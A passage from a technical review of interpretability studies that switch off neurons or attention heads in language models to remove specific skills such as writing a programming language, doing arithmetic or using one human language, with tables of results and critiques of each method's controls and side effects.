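| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

The cleanest result was for Go, where switching off 315 neurons, about one in four thousand, removed almost all of the model's ability to write the language. Java and Python scores hardly changed, but the C++ score fell by about a fifth.

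The gradient was essential. An earlier method, developed for human languages, considers only how often neurons activate. Switching off the "Python neurons" it selected lowered the Python score by only 8% but the JavaScript score by 36%, and switching off its "Java neurons" slightly improved the Java score. Selective pruning also relies on activations alone, so the same weakness may have affected its results.

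Switching off the neurons for one language often lowered scores in others too. Without its C++ neurons, Llama's Java score fell from 49.4 to 31.7, compared with 42.1 when random neurons were switched off. Switching off Qwen's C++ neurons lowered its Java score from 76.8 to 58.5, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. Java and C++ have similar syntax, but the effect was weaker in the other direction, and Llama still scored 43.3 in C++ without its Java neurons.

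Python and JavaScript overlapped even more in Llama. Removing the Python neurons cut Llama's JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2, almost as large a relative loss as in Python. In Qwen, the same experiment barely affected JavaScript, so how many neurons two languages share can depend on the model as well as on the languages.

The random controls are not fully reliable. In Llama, switching off 2,290 random neurons lowered the JavaScript score to 25.0, but switching off 4,656 lowered it only to 37.2. A single random draw can evidently include important neurons, so an average over many draws would be a better baseline. The number of neurons removed also explains a large part of some results. Qwen's Python score fell from 76.8 to 43.9 without its Python neurons and to 54.9 without the same number of random ones, so removing random neurons was enough to produce two thirds of the drop.

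### Neurons that all programming languages share

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* also identified 12,087 neurons in Llama and 27,086 in Qwen that score highly on all five languages. These make up less than 1% of each model's neurons. Switching them off reduced performance in every language to zero in both models. The paper presents them as a universal set for generating code.

Switching off the same number of random neurons also lowered Llama's score by 54% to 77%, depending on the language, and Qwen's by 49% to 69%. These losses are surprisingly large, given that mixture-of-experts models lost much less when researchers removed a random 10% of their neurons. One possible reason is that the study counts units in the attention layers as neurons, as well as those in the feed-forward layers. Models this sensitive to random damage would probably score zero after losing almost any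 set of highly active neurons.

There is separate evidence that models represent programs in a way that doesn't depend on the programming language. When the researchers gave Llama the same function in different languages, its internal vectors were most alike in the middle layers, roughly the eighth to the fifteenth. But the study measured the effect of switching off the 12,087 neurons only on code, so it doesn't show that they are specific to programming.

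The shared neurons may be ones that the model needs for any text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports such neurons in other models. In three models with about 70 billion weights each, switching off a small critical set reduced scores on every benchmark to zero, including HumanEval and tests of general knowledge. Performance stayed close to normal as the researchers switched off more of the set, then collapsed suddenly. Testing Llama and Qwen on English prose after switching off their shared neurons would show whether the same thing happened in those models.

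## Disabling arithmetic by knocking out attention heads and neurons

Arithmetic is easier to trace through a model than coding because a small calculation has one right answer, often a single token long, while there are many correct ways to write a program. Researchers can disable one part of the model and measure how the probability of the correct token changes. Most of them wanted to learn how models calculate, and they knocked out arithmetic to check their explanations. All the models they used date from 2024 or earlier.

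### How researchers find the parts

The simplest method is to disable one component, run the model on a set of calculations, count the errors, then restore the component and move on to the next. Yu and Ananiadou (2024) did this in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* by setting the parameters of one attention head at a time to zero.

Activation patching is a gentler method. Instead of silencing a component, the researcher replaces its output with the output that it produces on a different prompt. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, illustrate it with the prompt "226 − 68 =". They first run the model on another calculation, such as "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every component. Then they run "226 − 68 =" and swap in the stored output of a single head or feed-forward block. If that component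 matters, the model should become less confident of 158 and more confident of 38. They measure the effect as

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right]$$

where *P* is a probability before the swap and *P\** is the probability after it. For example, if the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while that of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the two terms are 2 and 3, and the effect is 2.5.

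The second prompt determines what the method finds. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, changed only the words that call for a calculation, turning "42 plus 34 is equal to" into "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Both prompts contain the same numbers, so a large effect suggests that a component helps with the calculation and doesn't just respond to digits. Zhang and colleagues also used a variant called path patching, which holds all the other heads at their original outputs to separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through later heads.

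### One calculation, step by step

Nikankin and colleagues traced how Meta's Llama 3 8B computes the answer to "226 − 68 =". The model represents every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens, one for each number and symbol.

The first feed-forward block adds numerical features to each number. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Three attention heads then copy information to the position of the equals sign, where the model produces its answer. A head in layer 2 copies the operator, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. These three heads help with all four basic operations. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads in total, while multiplication needs about twenty.

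From layer 16 on, neurons in the feed-forward blocks respond to the combined information and raise the probability of suitable answers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights promote the tokens for those numbers. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal vectors, but these succeeded only at the final position and only from about layer 16.

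Yu and Ananiadou found a similar chain in Llama-7B, an older Meta model, for "3 + 5 =". The most important neuron, in layer 28, favours the tokens "8", "eight", "VIII" and the words for eight in French, German and Italian. When they zeroed one head in layer 17, this neuron was undamaged but no longer received the input it needed, so its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95.

### Knocking out 1,024 heads one at a time

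Llama-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. Yu and Ananiadou knocked out the 1,024 heads one at a time and tested the model after each knockout on 1,600 problems with two-digit numbers, some of them written out in words. The intact model solved 74.8%. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points or less for 976 of the heads, and by 10 points or more for only three.

| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Without head 22 in layer 17 | Without head 9 in layer 15 | Without head 19 in layer 14 |
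|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 74.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Addition | 96.8 | 42.9 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| Subtraction | 94.4 | 72.3 | 84.6 | 93.2 |
| Multiplication | 56.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Division | 51.4 | 48.2 | 29.5 | 13.8 |

This experiment doesn't need a separate random control, because removing the other heads shows the effect of losing an ordinary one. Removing different heads also damages different operations. Without the head in layer 17, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on addition but almost none on division. Without the head in layer 14, it lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on division but little on addition.

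Knocking out a single head can badly damage addition or division in this model, but not multiplication. Even knocking out the head that mattered most for multiplication lowered accuracy on two-digit problems by only 11%. This fits with the larger number of heads that Nikankin and colleagues found for multiplication in Llama 3.

Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the important heads store memorized one-digit facts such as 5 + 2 = 7, which longer calculations also use. Their evidence is that knocking out the layer 17 head hurt one-, two- and three-digit addition about equally, with or without carrying. But a head that only fetched the numbers would produce the same pattern, because every addition needs them. The heads that Nikankin and colleagues traced in Llama 3 do this, so fetching seems the simpler explanation.

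How much arithmetic depends on a few heads also varies between models. In GPT-J, a model from 2021, the most damaging knockout of a single head lowered overall accuracy from 74.5% to 63.6%. Knocking out any one of the five most important heads left addition accuracy at 94% or higher, although one of these knockouts cut subtraction accuracy from 78.6% to 41.8%.

### Knocking out many heads together

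Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA2-7B by path patching and found that fewer than 5% had a noticeable effect. Most of these heads are in layers 12 to 17. Some focus on the numbers in the prompt, others on symbols or words such as "+" and "plus". To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average output on prompts without a calculation. Accuracy fell by around 70% as they knocked out heads in order of importance, but stayed within about 2% of its original level when they knocked out heads in random order.

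The effect carried over to problems not used to find the heads. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8%, a relative loss of two thirds. In one problem, Danny has 12 bottle caps and finds 53 more. The intact model began its answer with 6, the first digit of 65, while the damaged model began with 5. Asked to complete "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", the damaged model wrote 3 instead of 8, repeating the first year. Many of the same heads also mattered for calculating powers, and knocking out the five most important heads for that task lowered accuracy by more than 60%.

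Knocking out these heads could disable arithmetic with little effort, since the late neurons depend on them for information about the numbers. But the late neurons remain in the model, along with whatever they have learned about which answers go with which numbers. Further training might restore arithmetic just by opening another route for that information to reach them. Neither Yu and Ananiadou nor Zhang and colleagues retrained a model after knocking out its heads, so the skill may have been suppressed rather than removed.

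### A bag of heuristics

If one group of neurons carried out a procedure like column addition, deleting that group would remove the skill. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a procedure in Llama 3 8B and found many small rules instead, which they call a "bag of heuristics". Each rule belongs to one or more neurons and covers a particular numerical pattern. There are several types:

- a number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180;
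- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2;
- a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place;
- the two numbers are equal, which in subtraction favours the answer 0;
- for division only, the result is one of a few unrelated numbers.

No single rule determines the answer. A neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the probability of 158, but also of 157 and 163. A neuron for even results would rule out 157 and 163. The model outputs the right answer because the active neurons together raise its probability more than that of any other number.

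Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations. The model still gave the right answer nearly as high a score as usual. An automatic procedure then matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to at least one rule. The threshold for a match was generous, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule applied to 60% of the prompts that activated it most.

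Two ablations tested whether the rules affect the model's answers. In the first, Nikankin and colleagues deleted all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on calculations it had previously solved. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points where the rule applied, and by less where it didn't. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them.

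The second ablation deleted neurons from all the rules that applied to a single calculation. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. Yu and Ananiadou report a similar result in Llama-7B, where deleting the 99 most important neurons for each one-digit addition or subtraction made every answer wrong.

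These near-total losses are weaker evidence that arithmetic can be removed than they seem, because both experiments chose new neurons for each calculation. They show how to make a model fail at "226 − 68 =", but not at subtraction in general. Removing the whole skill would mean deleting the neurons for all calculations at once, which is a much larger set. No single neuron controls arithmetic, and deleting only some of the rules would probably make a model calculate less reliably.

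It is also hard to remove one operation and keep the others. Nikankin and colleagues chose 3,200 neurons for each operation, and the sets for any two operations shared, on average, 54% of their combined neurons. By my calculation, about 70% of each set also belongs to the other, so deleting the division neurons would delete most of the addition neurons too. Lee and colleagues removed multiplication and division by training instead, so they did not have to choose neurons.

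Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia at intervals during training and found that the rules accumulated gradually. The rules already accounted for most of the model's correct answers at the earliest point where it could calculate well, so they do not seem to replace an earlier, more compact mechanism. Models that split numbers into single digits may differ, since they could in principle learn a digit-by-digit procedure.

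### The same neurons in symbols, word problems and code

Ablating neurons chosen using bare equations would be of limited use if the model calculated with other neurons when it read a story or a Python program. In July 2026, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, using three Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion weights. They wrote the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and looked for neurons near the top of all three rankings.

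The format of a problem makes a big difference to performance. The eight-billion-weight model got 75.4% of multiplications right as equations, 96.9% as code and only 65.3% as word problems. But the most important neurons were often the same across formats. Overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it shrank as Naganna and colleagues added lower-ranked neurons, which were more specific to one format.

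Knocking out the shared neurons sharply reduced the model's support for the right answer in every format, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept enough of the shared neurons and replaced the activity of the other neurons in the late layers with its average, the model retained most of that support. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer was enough. The score used here compares the strength of the right answer with that of the model's top choice, so it doesn't directly show how many answers became wrong.

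Naganna and colleagues also studied calculations that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in shared neurons rather than from separate machinery for each format.

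The copying experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the percentages suggest. The neurons are in the layers where the model produces its answer, and the successful run had already solved the same problem, so copying their activations from that run may just supply the answer. The experiment does show that these neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, which is what matters for an ablation.

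A shared neuron may work differently from one format to another. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, although this agreement was well above chance. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

This overlap mostly helps removal, because a search based on equations should find many of the neurons that the model also uses for word problems and code, at least when it has to produce the result in one step. It also makes side effects more likely, since a program that calculates a total may need these neurons too. The overlap may also partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, when its coding weights were zeroed.

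### What else the knockouts damaged

Much of this research provides little evidence about side effects. Yu and Ananiadou tested their knockouts only on arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues also used arithmetic prompts in their ablations. Naganna and colleagues write that deleting arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but they attribute this to earlier work and did not test it themselves.

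Yu and Ananiadou included a random control in one of their neuron experiments. They identified 1,953 neurons in the first 16 layers of Llama-7B whose outputs, after passing through the attention layers, pointed to words for numbers or operations. Deleting these neurons lowered accuracy on one-digit addition and subtraction by 53.9%, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.6%. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, but deleting them might also have made the model worse at handling dates and prices.

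Zhang and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7B on the humanities subjects of MMLU, where knocking out the key heads lowered its score from 42.9% to 42.6%. The knockout evidently did not wreck the model. However, humanities questions are among the least mathematical in MMLU, and a model can answer them without using heads that focus on numbers. Physics questions or passages full of quantities would have been a harder test.

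Christ and colleagues measured general ability more thoroughly. They zeroed weights that matter for mathematics but not for other text. In five models with one to eight billion weights, this eliminated performance on GSM8K, while scores on MMLU and on RACE, a reading comprehension test, fell about as much as under random pruning. They repeated the experiment five times with different samples of text.

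Zeroing random weights can also harm a model, so matching the random control does not rule out side effects. Christ and colleagues tried eight settings, from the top 0.01% of the weights to the top 15%, and reported the best one for each comparison. For the smallest Llama model, this was 15%. The method zeroes fewer weights than that because it spares those that also rank in the top 15% for other text, and the random control zeroes the same smaller number. Even so, zeroing that many weights may do some damage wherever they are. They also took the text for the sparing step from RACE or MMLU, the same two benchmarks they used to measure side effects. The one they left out of that step is the fairer test.

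The method still worked, though with larger side effects, when Christ and colleagues chose the weights using a single mathematics problem and a single other text. They found that the mathematics weights were spread roughly evenly over the layers, unlike the heads and neurons in the circuit studies. The even spread is partly due to the method, which takes the same share of top-scoring weights from every layer before the sparing step.

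### Calculation and mathematical reasoning

To solve the word problem about Danny's bottle caps, a model has to work out from the story that it should add 12 and 53, and then add them. A model that has lost either ability gets the problem wrong, so a low score on word problems can't show which one is missing.

The collapse in GSM8K scores that Christ and colleagues report could come from losing only the ability to calculate, although they describe it as removing mathematical reasoning. Their models wrote out solutions in several steps, and an error in any step can spoil the final answer. To tell which ability was lost, one could ask the damaged model to write down the calculation without solving it, or give it a calculator.

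Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating them. They searched for important heads a second time, using problems from GSM8K. In the counterfactual versions, they replaced the request for a calculation with a different one, such as to describe the location of the gigabytes on a USB drive. Six of the ten most important heads were the same as for simple calculations. They then knocked out the six shared heads and the four new ones separately.

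| Heads knocked out | Loss on simple calculations | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Six found in both searches | 56% | 52% |
| Four found only with GSM8K | 2% | 26% |

The six common heads attend to numbers and operators, while the other four attend mainly to ordinary text, such as a full stop or the unit "GB". Zhang and colleagues think these four help the model understand the text. If they are right, a model can lose some of its ability to understand problems and still calculate almost as well. But the evidence is weak because the intact model solved only 14.6% of GSM8K.

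The table can't show whether the reverse is possible, with a model losing calculation but keeping its reasoning. Knocking out the six common heads lowered both scores, but it would have done so whether or not the model could still understand the problems. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work that makes the reverse plausible, in which models represented the operation a word problem called for before carrying it out.

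More direct evidence comes from an experiment that did not target arithmetic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from reciting passages of its training text. They looked for directions in which the model's average loss is nearly flat, so that changing the weights has little effect on it. In directions of high curvature, even a small change makes the loss rise quickly.

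Their reasoning is that machinery for general use affects the loss on many texts, so the curvature adds up. A direction that the model needs for only one memorized passage may matter a lot for that passage, but it hardly shows in an average over millions of tokens. To find such directions, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each feed-forward weight matrix *W*, they recorded which input directions *v* were common and which output directions *u* had a strong effect on the loss. They rewrote the matrix as a sum over pairs of directions and kept only some of the terms:

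$$W_{edited} = \sum_{(i,j) \in S} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top$$

The estimated curvature of a pair is the product λ<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>, where λ<sub>i</sub> measures the effect of the output direction on the loss and μ<sub>j</sub> measures the strength of the input direction. The set *S* contains the pairs with the highest curvature, up to a chosen share of the total. The edit deletes all other pairs.

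The edit suppressed recitation, but it also consistently impaired arithmetic and factual recall. The model could still reason logically, and it even improved on some reasoning tasks. It could also answer factual questions when the prompt contained the information.

This supports a separation between calculation and reasoning, although logic puzzles are not mathematics problems. It also fits the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with very few texts, so deleting it would barely change the average loss, and an edit aimed at memorized passages could easily remove it too. But the edit would be a poor way to remove only arithmetic, because it also removes facts.

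Merullo and colleagues found that the damage to a task corresponded to how strongly its data activated the deleted directions. This counts against another possible explanation, that arithmetic suffered simply because it is fragile. A slight disturbance can turn 158 into 157 but may leave a logical answer unchanged.

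## Switching off one human language in a multilingual model

A model's ability to use French or Japanese is also a skill. Languages ought to be easier to separate than arithmetic operations, because French and Japanese sentences share almost no tokens, while addition and division share most of their neurons in Llama 3. Several groups have looked for neurons that serve a single language and switched them off. Most of them wanted to explain how models trained mainly on English text process other languages. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

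### Finding the neurons by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method that later studies have reused. They ran models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each language and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active, meaning that its activation was above zero. If a neuron is active on a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of the tokens in language *k*, its entropy is

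$$H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Dividing by the sum turns the activation rates into shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the neuron's activity is spread over the languages. It is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language and highest for a neuron that is equally active in all of them.

Suppose a neuron is active on 72% of Chinese tokens, 4% of French tokens and 4% of Spanish tokens. The rates add up to 80%, so the shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and

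$$H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 2 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05) = 0.39.$$

Here is the same calculation for three other invented neurons:

| Neuron | Chinese | French | Spanish | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example above) | 72% | 4% | 4% | 0.39 |
| B | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0.69 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| D | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.39 |

Neuron D has the same entropy as neuron A but rarely activates. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues also required a high activation rate in at least one language, above 51.5% for LLaMA-2-70B. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They assigned each neuron to every language in which it passed the threshold, so neuron B could count as both French and Spanish.

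In LLaMA-2-70B, this method gave about 23,000 neurons for seven languages. English had 836, while the other six had between 5,000 and 6,200 each, so switching off one of these six languages affects about 0.25% of the model's neurons. The neurons were concentrated near the two ends of the network, with about 7,000 in the second layer and about 100 per layer in most of the middle.

### What LLaMA-2 lost

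Tang and colleagues found that switching off a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly in that language, both in LLaMA-2 and in four other model families. When they selected the neurons using entropy calculated from the average size of the activations instead of their frequency, switching off the Indonesian neurons also disrupted Spanish.

The researchers also had LLaMA-2-70B answer open-ended questions in six languages and asked GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 10. The last column shows the lowest grade each language received when they switched off another language's neurons.

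| Language of the questions | Intact | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off (lowest grade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
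| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off random neurons changed no grade by more than 0.26 points, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the ablations were much less selective than the perplexity results suggest. A language's grade fell by an average of 1.39 points when its own neurons were switched off and by 0.63 points when another language's were. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade slightly more than the Spanish one.

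Switching off the neurons for Chinese or Japanese also affected the other language, in both perplexity and grades. About a quarter of the two languages' neurons overlap, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the characters their writing systems share. Grades fell by 1.09 points for Chinese without the Japanese neurons, and by 0.55 for Japanese without the Chinese ones.

The intact model's low grades are another reason for caution. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training data was English, and none of the other six languages made up more than 0.16%, so the model was only modestly proficient in them to begin with.

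### Choosing neurons by their effect

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured how much removing a single neuron changes a layer's output, since a neuron can be active without having much effect. They assigned a neuron to French if the change exceeded a threshold for every French document in the sample. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers.

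Researchers tested two models with seven billion weights each, Vicuna and Mistral, on summarizing news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Switching off about 0.13% of the neurons reduced the average score from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made practically no difference.

These large losses don't show that the neurons are specific to one language. The method selects neurons without comparing languages, so a neuron that matters for all text can be labeled French. The test also covered only the four target languages.

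In further experiments, Zhao and colleagues applied a better criterion, that a model should keep its English while losing the other languages. When they switched off only those neurons in the last layers that were not associated with English, English summaries were as good as before. Summaries in the other languages scored only 1.1 points lower in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, a drop of about 5%. Most of the earlier collapse must therefore have come from switching off neurons in other layers or neurons also associated with English.

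### Choosing neurons by z-score

Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, studied BLOOM, a model whose training data was far more multilingual than LLaMA-2's. They gave the version with 7.1 billion weights the same 100 Bible verses in different languages, so that the meaning stayed constant while the language changed. For each neuron, they calculated how much it contributed to the similarity between the model's activations on different verses in the same language. They then standardized this contribution across languages:

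$$z_l = \frac{S_l - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *S<sub>l</sub>* is the neuron's contribution in language *l*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its contributions across all languages. A neuron belongs to a language if its z-score for that language is above 2. The table shows how much perplexity rose when Zeng and colleagues switched off each language's neurons.

| Neurons switched off | Share of all neurons | Rise in the same language | Rise in the other eight languages |
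|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 22% | 3–5% |
| Chinese | 6.3% | 47% | 4–7% |
| French | 2.9% | 20% | 1–2% |
| Spanish | 1.5% | 17% | 1–6% |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | 27% | 1–3% |
| Arabic | 9.4% | 309% | 47–109% |
| Vietnamese | 9.3% | 83% | 14–18% |
| Hindi | 4.5% | 220% | 6–12% |
| Indonesian | 3.1% | 1,498% | 3–6% |

As a control, switching off a random 10% of the neurons raised perplexity by 10–13% in every language.

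Indonesian is the clearest case of selective removal in any of these studies. Ablating its neurons raised Indonesian perplexity from about 21 to 330, while no other language got more than 6% worse. Ablating the French neurons raised French perplexity only from 9.6 to 11.5, so the model could still predict French well. The Arabic ablation had a strong effect on Arabic but wasn't selective. It damaged the other languages at least four times as much as the control did, even though the control removed slightly more neurons.

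### Neurons that several languages share

The weak results for French, Spanish and Portuguese may result from the use of z-scores. If a neuron contributes equally to two of nine languages and nothing to the other seven, its z-score for each of the two is 1.87, just below the cutoff. The method therefore spares most neurons that related languages share, which protects Spanish when the target is French but also leaves much of French in place.

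Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined these shared neurons in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* They combined the entropy with each neuron's highest activation rate in any language, then counted the languages in which the neuron was highly active. In a version of Mistral adapted for mathematics in ten languages, each language other than English had, on average, 613 neurons specific to it and another 2,006 that it shared with some but not all of the other languages.

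Switching off both the exclusive and non-exclusive neurons for a language lowered the model's school mathematics score in that language much more than switching off only the exclusive ones. A search limited to exclusive neurons would miss about three quarters of the relevant neurons and much of the skill.

Surprisingly, the more thorough ablation did not significantly harm the other languages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a language shares its neurons with many others, so each of those loses only a few. This result is more encouraging than LLaMA-2's grades for French and Spanish, but solving a mathematics problem requires less command of a language than writing an open-ended answer, so the test may have missed some of the damage.

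### Understanding a language and writing in it

A model that has lost French might no longer understand French questions, or it might understand them but be unable to reply in French. Low grades and high perplexity can't distinguish the two.

One of LLaMA-2's answers suggests that a model can still understand a language after its neurons for that language are switched off. Tang and colleagues asked the model, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the feelings of a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. It answered in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English when its Simplified Chinese neurons were off, and it put Latin letters in the middle of the mountain's Chinese name, but it still described a climber who was excited to have reached the top.

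The neurons also help determine which language a model writes in. LLaMA-2 answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text, that share rose to 99%, and the grade for the answers' content barely changed.

#### Early, middle and late layers

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate understanding from writing by switching off language neurons in different parts of the network. They believe that the early layers convert a question into a mostly English representation, the middle layers solve the task, and the last layers turn the result back into the original language. On XQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, accuracy changed by the following number of points:

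| Layers with language neurons off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Last | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |

Switching off neurons in the early layers preserved English, as required. But scores in the other languages only fell from about 54% to 46% in Vicuna and from 56% to 48% in Mistral, so the models retained most of their ability in those languages. In Vicuna, the middle layers matter more than the early ones, but they matter just as much for English as for the other languages.

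#### Transfer neurons

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the neurons that carry out these conversions. They ran sentences with the same meaning in different languages through Llama 3 8B and two other models. The vectors for these sentences were far apart in the early layers, closer in the middle and far apart again at the end. For each layer, Tezuka and Inoue calculated the average position of the vectors for each language, and another for a shared space based on English. They then scored every neuron by how much closer it brings a vector to its target:

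$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\cos(h_k + a_k w^{out},\, C) - \cos(h_k,\, C)\right]$$

In this formula, *h<sub>k</sub>* is the vector for sentence *k* just before the feed-forward block, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the neuron's activation, *w<sup>out</sup>* are its outgoing weights, and *C* is the target position. Inbound neurons, in the first 20 layers, move a sentence's vector towards the shared space, and outbound neurons, in the last 12, move it towards the language of the answer.

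Tezuka and Inoue switched off 1,000 inbound neurons in Llama 3, 0.2% of the total, and the model became much worse at answering short factual questions in some languages. They used questions that the intact model could mostly answer, and scored the answers by how much their words overlapped with those of the correct ones.

| Language | Intact | Inbound neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
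| Italian | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Inbound neurons are clearly important, but switching them off isn't a way to remove just one language. The inbound neurons for Dutch and Italian have 75% of their combined total in common, and they respond to other languages almost as much as to their own.

It is also unclear why the losses were largest in Italian and Dutch. The ablation disrupted the match between English sentences and their translations more for Japanese and Korean, so one would expect the largest losses in those languages.

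The scoring may exaggerate some of the losses. With transfer neurons switched off, the models sometimes gave a sensible answer in the wrong language, such as English for an Italian question or Chinese for a Japanese one. The model had understood the question, but its answer earned few points because the words didn't match the expected ones. Scoring can't explain all the losses, since Tezuka and Inoue found similar ones on MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test. Answers in the wrong language also lowered the mathematics scores of Zhang and colleagues, who counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the right language.

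Outbound neurons are much more specific to one language than inbound neurons. Whether a sentence is in Korean explains 76% of the variation in activation for the ten highest-scoring outbound neurons for Korean, compared with 1% for the top inbound neurons. A search for language-specific neurons will therefore tend to find neurons for writing a language rather than understanding it.

If so, a model might need little training to recover a language, because it would mainly have to relearn how to write it. None of these studies retrained a model after the ablation, but Zhao and colleagues improved an intact Mistral by several points in multiple languages by training only its language neurons on 400 documents per language. Damaged neurons might respond to retraining just as easily.

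### Doubts about task performance

In some later experiments, perplexity rose with little effect on what the model could do. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, used the entropy method on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, which has 12 billion weights. They trained both models on English examples of two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD, then tested them in other languages with the relevant neurons set to zero. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers a question about a passage using words from the passage.

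| Model and language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, neurons off | XQuAD, intact | XQuAD, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |

Setting the neurons to zero did not significantly reduce performance on XNLI, but on XQuAD the models lost between 22% and 67% of their exact answers in these languages. In Chinese, Mistral's XQuAD score fell from 47 to 14. Mondal and colleagues conclude that the intervention does not significantly reduce task performance. This fits better for neurons they chose with a different method, based on unusually high activations, because setting those to zero left most XQuAD scores almost unchanged.

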